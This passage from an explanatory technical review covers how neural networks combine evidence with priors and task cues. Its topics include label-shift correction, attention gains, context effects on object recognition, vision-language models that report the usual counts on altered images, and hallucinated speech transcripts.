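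In a further experiment, 20 people rotated one pattern to match another. Their matches shifted about 0.7° towards the expected angle when the pattern was 20° or 30° away from it. *TAVAE* (2026), a network model of the visual cortex, explains such shifts as the result of combining imprecise evidence with a prior fitted to angles that occur unequally often. As with Bang and Rahnev's early cues, some of the shift could come from the decision.

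Huang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a network adapted from Predify. They trained it on 600 images to compare the angles of two patterns. The expected angle appeared in 480 of the images, and angles at each of the four distances from it appeared in 30. They repeated the training 12 times and measured how much accuracy improved at each distance. A curve with a dip around its peak fitted the improvements better than a plain bell curve in 10 of the 12 networks, and in 11 of 12 when the task was to compare stripe spacing.

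They then trained the same network without predictive feedback, and neither curve fitted significantly better than the other. Training a separate network is a better control than weakening the feedback in a finished one. But the lack of a significant difference between the fits doesn't prove that the dip had gone. Comparing the dip's size directly in the two kinds of network would be stronger evidence.

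Practice easily explains the peak, since the expected angle had 16 times as many training images as any other angle. The dip is harder to explain this way, because all four distances from the expected angle had the same number of training images. If the dip is real, an expectation helps least with stimuli that resemble the expected one without matching it. An average over all unexpected stimuli, such as the bias index, would hide this.

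### Correcting for changed frequencies

A network's prior becomes wrong when the frequencies change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a medical classifier during an outbreak, when a once rare disease becomes a likely diagnosis. If nothing else has changed, Bayes' rule provides an exact correction that requires no retraining. For each class y, multiply the network's probability by the ratio of the new frequency to the old one:

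corrected p(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · new p(y) / old p(y)

The results are then divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. Suppose a network trained on our two stimuli gives A 80% and B 20%, and the two have become equally common. Dividing by the old frequencies gives 0.80/0.70 = 1.14 for A and 0.20/0.06 = 3.33 for B. After rescaling, A has 26% and B has 74%, so the answer changes from A to B. The correction moves the threshold back to the middle. In the first example, that would raise accuracy from 51% to 69% at d' = 1 and from 87% to 93% at d' = 3.

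The correction requires both the old and the new frequencies. The old ones are easy to count for six artificial stimuli but much harder to determine for a large pretrained model. The correction also assumes that each class still produces the same distribution of inputs, which is called label shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) contrasts this with cases in which the relationship between inputs and classes has changed in an unknown way, which are generally hard to adapt to. Added noise also breaks the assumption, because it makes the evidence weaker than it was in training. Applying the right frequencies to the network's old probabilities then no longer gives the right threshold.

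Finally, the network's probabilities must be accurate, or calibrated. Many networks are overconfident. If the network in the example had given A 99% when the correct figure was 80%, the corrected probability of A would be 89% instead of 26%, and the answer would remain wrong. A network that is well calibrated on its training data still needs the correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier, calibrated on two equally common classes, needs it when one class grows to 80% of cases.

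Often, nobody knows the new frequencies, and the test data have no labels. Counting the network's answers is unreliable because the old prior has already influenced them. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, compare several alternatives:

- Expectation maximisation corrects the probabilities using a first guess at the frequencies, averages them over the test set to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.
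- The confusion-matrix method measures how often the network mistakes each class for another on labelled data, then works backwards from its average output on the test set.
- Their own method, LEIP, counts the most confident answers first. It uses that count as the prior for the next most confident answer, adds the result to the count, and continues down the list.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changed the class frequencies of the test set drastically, so that some classes almost disappeared. The table shows the average squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old frequencies, multiplied by 1,000, over 50 such changes:

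| Method | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Counting answers | 50.1 | – |
| Confusion matrix | 5.27 | 4.66 |
| Expectation maximisation | 14.06 | 3.16 |
| LEIP | 12.62 | 2.07 |

Calibration reduced the errors of expectation maximisation and LEIP by more than three-quarters. Without calibration, the confusion-matrix method was the most accurate, because it measures the network's mistakes instead of relying on its probabilities. Other methods, such as the one in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025), track frequencies that keep changing while the network is in use.

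Better frequency estimates did not reliably improve classification. When Zhang and colleagues used the estimates to correct the classifier, overall accuracy rose slightly under the most extreme changes in class frequency and did not change significantly under milder ones. Under the extreme changes, accuracy averaged over classes fell markedly, because the corrected network was less likely to choose the classes that had become rare. Similarly, in the threshold example at d' = 1, the prior improves overall accuracy but leaves almost none of the rare stimuli correctly identified. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm done by missing a rare case, which may be great if the rare class is a serious disease.

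The correction also can't supply information the network failed to extract. In the noisy tests by Kular and colleagues, the layers contained less information about the rare stimuli than about the common one. Reweighting the six output probabilities would move the thresholds between the answers, but the rare stimuli would remain harder to tell apart. Making them easier to distinguish would require further training with more examples of them.

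## Task cues that select relevant features

A task cue can help even when all the answers are equally likely. BRIMs used its own state to select inputs. Most of the networks below instead receive a separate signal, such as a recording of the voice to follow, that indicates which features matter. Written instructions to a language model serve the same purpose.

### What a gain can do

Gating by a cue multiplies each feature by a gain that depends on the task. If xᵢ is the activity of feature i and c is the cue, the next stage receives

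gated xᵢ = gᵢ(c)·xᵢ

A gain above 1 amplifies the feature, a gain between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a gain of 0 removes it.

Suppose a network has to choose between two equally likely alternatives by adding up two channels. The alternatives differ by 1 on the target channel, where the noise has a variance of 1. The distractor channel has a variance of 4 and contains no information about the answer. In the table, d' is the difference between the alternatives divided by the standard deviation of the sum:

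| Gain on target | Gain on distractor | Difference | Variance | d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (no cue) | 1 | 5 | 0.45 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.25 (right cue) | 1 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 1 (wrong cue) | 0.25 | 4.06 | 0.12 | 52% |
| 1 | 0 (right cue) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| 0 | 1 (wrong cue) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 50% |

If the channel cued as less relevant gets a gain of 0.25, a correct cue raises accuracy by about 8 points and a wrong cue, which swaps the gains, lowers it by about 6 points. Gating therefore improves average accuracy only if the cue is right more than about 43% of the time. Removing the less relevant channel altogether is better than a gain of 0.25 only if the cue is right more than about 57% of the time, so gating should be weaker when the cue is unreliable.

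Only the ratio of the two gains matters here. Doubling both would double the signal and the noise and leave d' unchanged, unless a later stage added noise. The cue is useful only because the relevant channel changes from trial to trial. If the same channel always mattered, training could build the right gains into the weights.

A wrong cue does limited damage in this example because the distractor doesn't favour either answer. It can do more damage when the distractor is a second voice, which favours the word that the other person is saying. If a listener gets 40% of words right without a cue, 80% with a correct cue and none with a wrong one, the cue has to be correct more than half the time to improve accuracy.

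### Looking for one kind of object

Luo, Roads and Love (2020), in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, added gains to VGG16 after the fourth of its five blocks, where the network has 512 features. Each feature has a single gain that applies at every position in the image. The gains start at 1 and can't go below 0. Training changes only these 512 gains, not the network's other 138 million parameters.

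The researchers trained separate gains for each of 200 target classes, such as tabby cats. The experimenter supplies the cue by choosing which gains to load, so the cue doesn't depend on the image. The parameter α controls the intensity of attention by setting how much the target class counts in training. At α = 0.001, all 1,000 ImageNet classes count equally and the gains don't favour the target. At 0.5, the target counts as much as the other 999 classes combined. At 1, only images of the target count, so a network could do perfectly in training by always predicting the target.

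They used three kinds of test image:

- ordinary ImageNet photographs
- blends of two photographs, each at half brightness
- natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, such as a dragonfly that one network labelled a banana

Half the images in each test contained the target. When the target was among the network's five most probable answers, this counted as a hit if the image contained the target and a false alarm if it did not.

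Hits and false alarms both increased with α in all three tests. Sensitivity (d') rose and then fell. Among the five values of α tested, it was highest at 0.5 for ordinary and blended photographs and at 0.999 for natural adversarial images. Luo and colleagues describe the best level as moderate, although their list of settings labels 0.999 as strong attention. They tested no values between 0.002 and 0.5, so the position of each peak is approximate.

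The higher d' shows that the gains made the network better at detecting the target, not just more likely to name it. The network with α = 0.001 is a good control for this because it also has a trained layer of gains. Luo and colleagues also compared the gains with a standard alternative, retraining the network's final layer for each target. Retraining changes about 4.1 million weights instead of 512, but it gave a lower d' on all three kinds of image. They suggest this is because the final layer can only reweight features that the earlier layers have already computed.

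One example is a photograph of a dalmatian that many people can't make out until someone tells them what it shows. Without a cue, VGG16's top answer was "shower curtain", with a probability of 5%. With the gains for dalmatians applied, it gave "dalmatian" a probability of 55%. This example alone doesn't show whether the gains improved perception or just made the network more likely to answer "dalmatian". They might also have produced that answer for a similar picture without a dog.

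In this study, the trials closest to a wrong cue are those without the target. How much the extra false alarms matter depends on how often the target occurs. Suppose a cued network has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. About 82% of its detections are correct when half the images contain the target, but only about 4% are correct when one image in a hundred contains it. The study also counts hits and false alarms only for the target class, so these counts don't measure how well a network looking for a spaniel still recognises a cat.

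### Following one voice

Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026), in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, built a network that computes its gains from an example. The example, or cue, is a two-second recording of one person speaking. The network then receives a mixture in which the same person says something else while other people talk or other sounds play. It must identify which of 800 words the cued person says in the middle of the mixture.

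The cue passes through the same layers as the mixture. At each stage, the network averages every feature's activity over the duration of the cue. If this average is m, the feature's gain is

g = θ₁ + (1 − θ₁) / (1 + e^(−θ₂·(m − θ₃)))

The network learns θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ during training, and all the features at a stage share them. If, for illustration, their values are 0.1, 4 and 0.5, a feature with an average of 1 in the cue gets a gain of 0.89, while a feature with an average of 0 gets 0.21. When the mixture arrives, the features typical of the cued voice pass through almost unchanged and the others become weaker.

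These gains never exceed 1, but each stage then normalises its activity by rescaling it to a standard spread. Weakening the distractor's features therefore also makes the target's features relatively stronger.

Griffith and colleagues trained ten networks with different architectures on almost 4 million mixtures and compared them with 195 people. Networks and people were about equally accurate. Both did better when the competing speaker was of the other sex or spoke Mandarin instead of English. Both sometimes reported the distractor's word, more often when the target voice was quieter or the two speakers were of the same sex. People made this mistake slightly more often than the networks did.

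In the two-channel example, similar voices put part of the distractor on the target's channel, where a gain can't remove it without also removing the target. Griffith and colleagues conclude that some human failures are an inevitable result of this overlap and not just lapses of concentration. That conclusion holds for networks with this kind of gain, which depends only on the cue. A system that also used the mixture to set its gains might separate some of the voices that these networks confuse.

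To find out whether the design mattered, they trained alternatives and measured how far each one's results were from people's across 200 experimental conditions. The measure is the root-mean-square difference between proportions, so 0 would be a perfect match:

| Network | Difference from people |
|---|---|
| Gains at every stage, before normalisation | 0.074 |
| Gains only at the first stage | 0.134 |
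| No gains, with the cue as an extra input | 0.164 |
| Gains at every stage, after normalisation | 0.172 |
| Gains only at the last stage | 0.219 |

The alternatives also tended to identify fewer words. But each one used a single architecture, while the main result averages ten, so chance differences in training could explain part of the gaps. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough network without gains could probably learn to do the same with enough data.

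The researchers compared each stage's response to the mixture with its responses to the target and the distractor alone. Even with gains at every stage, the response to the mixture became clearly more like the response to the target than the response to the distractor only in the later stages. This difference didn't build up in the later stages of networks with random weights, so it depends on training.

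The cue was always a recording of the target speaker at the target location, and accuracy changed little with the cue's length. The experiments did not test a cue from a third person who was absent from the mixture. Under the formula, such a cue would favour whichever voice in the mixture resembled it more.

### Cues that the network has to interpret

*Flexible Context-Driven Sensory Processing in Dynamical Vision Models* (Govindarajan, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes DCnet, a network that receives a picture of a colour, a shape or both as a cue. It then receives a scene of 3 to 10 objects and must count those that match the cue, so a red cube can be a target in one trial and a distractor in the next.

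While the cue is visible, DCnet averages each feature's activity over the whole picture to get a list of numbers, e. Learned weights turn e into two more lists, r₁ and r₂. The gains that multiply the features of the scene are

m = e·(r₁ ⊗ r₂) = (e·r₁)·r₂

The symbol ⊗ stands for the table formed by multiplying every number in r₁ by every number in r₂. Its rows are all multiples of one another, which means the table has rank one. For 100 features the table has 10,000 entries, but the 200 numbers in r₁ and r₂ determine them all, hence the name "low-rank modulation". If e is (1, 0.5), r₁ is (0.8, 0.4) and r₂ is (1, 0.2), then e·r₁ is 1 and the gains are 1 and 0.2. The version in the paper's appendix also applies a sigmoid to the table, after which it no longer strictly has rank one.

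On new scenes, DCnet was right in 99% of trials with a colour cue, 95% with a shape cue and 73% with a combination. When the researchers trained it without the top-down connections, accuracy was 38%, compared with 17% for guessing. These connections are the main route by which the cue can affect how the network processes the scene, so the result is clearer evidence that the cue matters than that multiplication does.

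Govindarajan and colleagues also tested ordinary image networks that received the cue and the scene together as one input. These did worse than DCnet on new scenes. With colours and shapes absent from training, DCnet reached 55%, while the best of the other networks did no better than guessing. DCnet also differs from them in several other ways, including recurrence and separate excitatory and inhibitory units, so its low-rank gains may not be the only reason it did better.

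Accuracy is lower with combined cues, as we would expect from gains that apply across the whole scene. To find blue cylinders, a network can strengthen the features for blue and for cylinders, but this also strengthens the responses to blue cubes and red cylinders. In one error the researchers show, DCnet seems to have counted either a cyan cylinder or a partly hidden blue cube as a blue cylinder.

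Similar distractors also made DCnet less certain in a simpler task. After further training, it judged whether a disc of the cued colour was present among one to seven others, with 95% accuracy. Adding more discs lowered its certainty when their colour was close to the target's, but hardly affected it when their colour was clearly different. This resembles the problem with same-sex voices, since a gain for one shade also lets through similar shades.

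### Keeping the distractor out of the choice

A network can also take in a distractor without letting it affect the answer. The best-known example comes from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013), in which monkeys saw a cloud of moving red and green dots and were cued to report either the main direction of motion or the more common colour. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions, contained evidence about both motion and colour, whichever one the animal had to report. This suggests that the brain did not block the irrelevant feature early, since that would have left little trace of it in the prefrontal cortex.

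The researchers then trained a recurrent network on a similar task and found that it also received both kinds of evidence in full. The cue changed what happened next. In a simplified version, the network's state consists of two numbers, a choice value that it keeps and a second value that soon fades. Suppose a piece of motion evidence adds 0.5 to the choice value and 1 to the second value, while colour evidence adds 0.5 to the choice value and −1 to the second. With the motion cue, half of the second value flows into the choice value as it fades. With the colour cue, the network subtracts half of it instead:

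| Evidence | Lasting effect on the choice with the motion cue | Lasting effect on the choice with the colour cue |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Colour | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

The irrelevant evidence affects the state briefly and then cancels out, so a distractor can appear in a network's activity even when selection works. A test of selection therefore has to measure whether the distractor changes the answer.

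The cue in this network is an added input, not an explicit gain, but it can still change how strongly a unit responds because the units are nonlinear. With a tanh activation function, the slope of a unit's response is 1 when its input is 0 but only 0.07 when the cue raises that input to 2, so new evidence changes the unit's output about 14 times less.

### Cues that act through inhibition

In *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks*, Aquino, Kim and Rungratsameetaweemana (2026) looked for the connections that carry out this kind of selection. In their recurrent networks, as in the brain, each unit either excites or inhibits the units it connects to, which makes disinhibition possible. Suppose unit A inhibits unit B, and B inhibits unit C. A cue that excites A silences B, which lets C respond to its input without the cue exciting C itself.

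The networks received two stimuli separated by a delay and had to classify them as matching or different. In the harder version, each stimulus had a value of +1 or −1 on each of two streams. One cue indicated which stream to compare, and the other stream was the distractor. Another cue indicated whether to give the normal answer or its opposite. The researchers trained 20 networks on each version to over 95% accuracy. The activity of the trained networks distinguished the first stimulus's value better on the relevant stream than on the irrelevant one.

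They then halved the strength of selected connections. Weakening connections between inhibitory units caused severe errors. In one network, weakening the inhibition of units that preferred the "opposite" cue made the network give the normal answer whichever cue it received. Weakening connections from inhibitory to excitatory units also affected accuracy. Weakening connections from excitatory to inhibitory units had a modest effect, and weakening those between excitatory units had very little.

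Comparing several types of connection is more informative than a single ablation because it shows that halving connection strength doesn't always make these networks fail. Connections between inhibitory units were the rarest type, so their number can't explain the result. However, the same percentage reduction may disturb a network more if the connections were strong to begin with.

In another version, only a higher module received the cue and only a lower one received the stimuli. The cue still influenced the lower module's activity, and weakening connections between its inhibitory units reduced accuracy. But the researchers trained this version only on the task with one stream, where the cue determines how to answer, not which stimulus to ignore. The results therefore show that top-down information reached the lower module, but the task did not test whether that information protects the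 module from a distractor.

### Late and unclear cues

Aquino and colleagues presented the cues either before or after the first stimulus. With one stream, the timing made little difference. With two, accuracy was lower when the cues came early, which they attribute to the network having to remember the cues for longer. When the cues came late, the network had to remember both streams instead, but these were only two values, each +1 or −1. Remembering two overlapping sentences until the cue arrived would be much harder.

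Other designs depend on the order of the cue and the scene. DCnet computes its gains from whichever input comes first, so if the scene came before the cue, it would use the scene to set the gains for the cue.

Vedovati and Ching (2024), in *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics*, studied noisy cues. Their recurrent networks received a point on a circle, stored it during a delay and then gave a response that depended on which of four contexts applied. The cue was a list of four numbers, 1 for the correct context and 0 for the others, with Gaussian noise added.

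They compared two ways for the cue to act. It could add a constant input to each unit, as in the network of Mante and colleagues, or it could change the strength of the connections. In the second case, when context k applies, the connection from unit j to unit i changes from J to

J·(1 + α·Hᵢₖ·Hⱼₖ)

where α and H set how strongly the context affects each connection. A third kind of network combined the two mechanisms.

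The researchers trained all the networks with a cue noise level of 1, then increased the noise. Responses became more variable in networks with only one of the two mechanisms, but stayed almost as consistent as at the training level in networks with both. The results are averages over 150 separately trained networks. The combined network was also the most stable when the noise was in the stimulus instead of the cue, though its advantage was smaller.

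The training noise was already considerable. If the noise level is a standard deviation, the right context has the largest of the four numbers in only about 55% of single samples. The cue lasts for the whole trial, so a network can average out the noise if it changes from moment to moment. If the cue were wrong throughout the trial, averaging would only make the network more certain of the wrong context.

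The combined network may have done better simply because it had more weights to learn and could learn how strongly each mechanism should act, whereas the researchers fixed this strength in advance for the other networks. Letting all the networks learn the strength would make the comparison fairer. This task had no distractor either, so it tested how well a network identifies its context but not how well it then ignores irrelevant input.

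### A correct cue that doesn't say enough

Even with a correct cue, a network may still have to work out whether the other input is helpful or misleading. In the audiovisual experiment that Tugsbayar and colleagues report in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, networks identified handwritten digits accompanied by spoken ones, or spoken digits accompanied by handwritten ones. The second input either resolved an ambiguity or was misleading.

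At first the researchers trained networks to name only images or only sounds, with no cue about the type of trial. The networks could still learn when to use the sound, because the image shows whether it is ambiguous. Without the sound, accuracy on ambiguous images can be at most about 50%, but the networks reached 84% to 91%. When the image was clear and the sound was misleading, they reached 80% to 95%.

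The networks had visual and auditory layers and differed mainly in the direction of the connections between the two. In the "brainlike" network, based on human anatomy, the visual layers sent bottom-up signals to the auditory layers and received feedback from them. The "reversed" network did the opposite. The feedback multiplied activity, and in a later version it also provided a weak direct input. A control with no top-down connections was about as accurate as the brainlike network with this later type of feedback. A reviewer pointed out that the experiments show no gain in performance from multiplicative feedback, and the researchers replied that they were not claiming one.

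They then trained networks on all the tasks together and gave the output region a cue that indicated whether to name the image or the sound. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, averaged over ten seeds:

| Cue | Cued input | Other input | Brainlike | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the image | Ambiguous | Matches | 90.9% | 86.9% |
| Name the image | Clear | Misleading | 86.4% | 28.5% |
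| Name the sound | Ambiguous | Matches | 98.2% | 90.0% |
| Name the sound | Clear | Misleading | 89.7% | 92.5% |

The reversed network usually failed to ignore a misleading sound when it was cued to name the image. A network that always named the sound would show the same pattern. It would be right in the first and last rows, often right in the third and always wrong in the second. Two of three networks with randomly chosen connection directions had the same difficulty, scoring 40% and 43% in the second row.

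The reversed network could learn to ignore sounds, since it scored about 94% on such trials when it trained only on images. Tugsbayar and colleagues suggest that the spoken digits were less varied and easier to learn, so some networks came to rely on them too much. The results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 25 points for the reversed network in the second row, so whether a network learned to follow its cue depended partly on chance.

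The brainlike network's bias toward vision protected it from misleading sounds, but misleading images affected it slightly more than they affected the other networks. When both inputs were ambiguous and disagreed, it gave the image's label 62% of the time and the sound's label 23% of the time. The reversed network gave the image's label 23% of the time and the sound's label 67% of the time.

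## Scene and language expectations that override the evidence

A network can have strong expectations without any feedback connections or cues. If most cows in its training photographs stand on grass, it will learn to use grass as evidence for a cow. If "tea" often follows "a cup of" in its training text, it will give "tea" a high probability before the next sound arrives. These are priors, like those networks learn from unequal stimulus frequencies, but they change with the surroundings or the preceding words.

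### Evidence plus language prior

In a speech recogniser, the decoder writes the transcript one word at a time. Let x be the recording, h the words so far and w a candidate for the next word. By Bayes' rule, the decoder's score for w is

log p(w | x, h) = log p(x | w, h) + log p(w | h) + constant

The first term, the evidence, measures how well the word explains the sound. The second is the language prior. The constant is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. Recent recognisers learn the sum directly, without separate parts for the two terms, but the evidence and the prior both still influence the result.

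Suppose the words so far are "a cup of", and the language prior favours "tea" over "key" by 200 to 1. On the natural log scale, that is 5.3. The table shows what happens when the speaker unexpectedly says "key", and when nobody says anything:

| Recording | Evidence, "tea" to "key" | Log of the evidence | Total with the prior | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear "key" | 1 to 1,000 | −6.9 | −1.6 | key |
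| Noisy "key" | 1 to 10 | −2.3 | 3.0 | tea |
| Silence | 1 to 1 | 0 | 5.3 | tea |

The prior overrides noisy speech but not clear speech. It would have corrected the transcript if the speaker had said "tea" and noise had made it sound more like "key". In silence, the transcript depends only on the prior. The transcript should then be empty, so the recogniser has to score "no more words" above any word.

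### Objects in unlikely places

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone correctly predicted the missing object's class 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

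They also pasted objects onto new backgrounds. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on images from the nine classes:

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
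| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Cutting and pasting lowers accuracy even when the new background fits, so the effect of a misleading background is the difference in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds. That difference is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet reduced the reliance on backgrounds. They also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. Like an adversarial test, this search shows that such errors are possible but doesn't measure how often they happen.

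A condition with almost no surroundings is necessary to separate the benefit of fitting context from the harm of misleading context. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, included one. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and typed a word for the marked object. The networks were DenseNet, which receives only the object and a few pixels around it, and the researchers' own CRTNet, which also receives the whole scene. Object sizes are in degrees of visual angle:

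| | Size | Natural scene | Pasted into a fitting scene | Pasted into a misleading scene | Minimal surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5–1° | 56.0% | 18.8% | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| People | 7–9° | 88.7% | 70.7% | 59.0% | 77.4% |
| CRTNet | 0.5–1° | 50.2% | 43.9% | 10.6% | 17.4% |
| CRTNet | 7–9° | 92.9% | 87.7% | 66.4% | 83.0% |
| DenseNet | 0.5–1° | 13.1% | 10.0% | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| DenseNet | 7–9° | 74.9% | 67.2% | 63.5% | 74.9% |

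Natural surroundings raised people's accuracy by 46 points for the smallest objects and by 11 for the largest, as we would expect if context matters more when the object is hard to see. Misleading surroundings reduced their accuracy by 42% on the smallest objects and 24% on the largest.

Some of this loss comes from the pasting. DenseNet receives almost no context, yet its accuracy on large objects fell by 11 points in misleading scenes and by 8 in fitting ones. Comparing fitting with misleading scenes mostly removes the effect of pasting. For large objects, the difference in accuracy is 21 points for CRTNet, 12 for people and 4 for DenseNet.

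CRTNet has a mechanism for limiting the harm. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and its context, and estimates its confidence p in the first:

final prediction = p·(object alone) + (1 − p)·(object with context)

A clear object should therefore override its surroundings. This weighting helps, since accuracy fell when it was removed and the model always used the context. But the table shows that CRTNet still scores 17 points lower on large objects in misleading scenes than on large objects with minimal surroundings.

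Later architectures also depend on context. Bersch, Tran and Roig (*How Far Is Too Far?*, 2026) tested 35 networks, including vision transformers and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. They pasted objects into scenes that were less and less related to them, and measured how related two classes are by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use to recognise each class. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most related scenes to the least related, and it trended downward for every network.

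The steady decline depends on that measure of distance, since distances from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of word meanings, gave a different curve. It also depends on the scene. Natural landscapes caused most of the harm, while in some scenes with human activity or objects, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene.

Bersch and colleagues found that one vision transformer sometimes gave the wrong answer even though many image patches still indicated the right object. A method that gave these patches another chance to influence the answer raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. They measured this gain on the same images they used to develop the method, so it may be smaller on new images.

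### Counting what is usually there

A vision-language model passes the output of an image network to a language model, which answers questions about the image. Training teaches the model facts such as how many legs a dog has, so it may be able to answer with little use of the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering familiar subjects. The researchers gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and changed flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. They also made grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

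The five models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar version. Several changes to the test affected accuracy on the altered images:

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neutral question | 17.05% |
| Instruction to use only what is visible | 18.92% |
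| Request to double-check the answer | 19.75% |
| Subject's name written above the image | 12.56% |
| Background removed | 38.14% |

Telling the models to rely on the image added less than 2 points. Removing the background added 21 points, but this may have both removed a cue to the familiar answer and made the altered parts easier to find.

The perfect score on unaltered images doesn't prove that the models can count, because recalling the usual number gives the same answer. Some questions were also difficult in themselves, such as counting the lines on a Go board, where every model scored zero. The optical illusions, by contrast, had yes-or-no answers, so chance performance of about 51% raised the overall average. The other six tasks averaged 11.4%.

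Vo and colleagues tested whether the image network in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, captures how many legs an animal has. A simple classifier trained on the image network's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy. The full model scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, and answered "4" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. The image network had captured the information, but the language model didn't use it. The prior may not be the only reason, since the full model scored only 65.5% at telling four plain rectangles from five.

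### Tests on newer models

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, designed a fairer test of the prior. It has 554 pairs of images that differ in one countable feature, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and most of the counts are small. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5:

| | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
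| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The best model on altered images, Gemma-4-31B, scored 64.6%. Overall, the models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors on altered images, so most were not random miscounts. The human figures slightly overstate what one person can do, because each answer is the majority vote of 25 people.

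The models were more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. They gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of the images with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. This is consistent with the models adding visual evidence to a prior expectation, since an extra ear provides evidence against the usual count, while a missing one leaves only an empty space.

These results are for models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four models from two families raised accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.8 points. Telling the models that some images were altered and asking them to count only what was visible raised the average accuracy of all 16 models on altered images by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. This instruction had little effect on ordinary images.

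Accuracy also varies with the subject of the image. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original images but only 15.1% on altered ones, where 84.5% of its answers followed the prior. But on altered images from industry, it was right 85.1% of the time. On the original test by Vo and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 30.72%. Its score of 84.7% on chess pieces was the main reason the average was that high, and it scored 4.8% on animal legs.

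Some later models may do much better on that test. AnotherWrapper, a website that compares AI models, lists scores of 83.6% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro and 58.4% for its smaller Seed 2.0 Mini. These scores are weaker evidence than a published experiment, but they suggest that the 2025 results may no longer hold for every model.

Both the image and the question can trigger the prior. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, accuracy hardly changed, so the models did not need the name to retrieve the usual count. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, probably because it made the subject harder to recognise.

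Wording can still matter in other tasks. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) describes cases in which a model answered questions about the visual evidence correctly but changed its final answer when the text was reworded, even though both wordings contained the same visual cues. The researchers constructed these cases to show that the problem can occur, so they don't indicate how common it is.

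### Transcripts of silence

Speech recognisers sometimes output sentences that nobody said. The best-known measurements concern Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences absent from the audio, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described violence or invented associations between people or things.

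Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses or weak vocal activity, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Such passages contain little evidence for any word, so the language prior has more influence. The 1% figure may therefore not apply to fluent speech.

The rates are much higher for clips that contain no speech at all. In these tests, any text counts as invented:

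| Recogniser | Source of the figure | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Barański and colleagues, 2025 | 40.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Aparin and colleagues, 2026 | 86.9% |
| Whisper small | Aparin and colleagues, 2026 | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-ASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM*, 2026 | 25.2% |
| Seed-ASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM*, 2026 | 25.2% |
| FunASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM*, 2026 | 29.3% |

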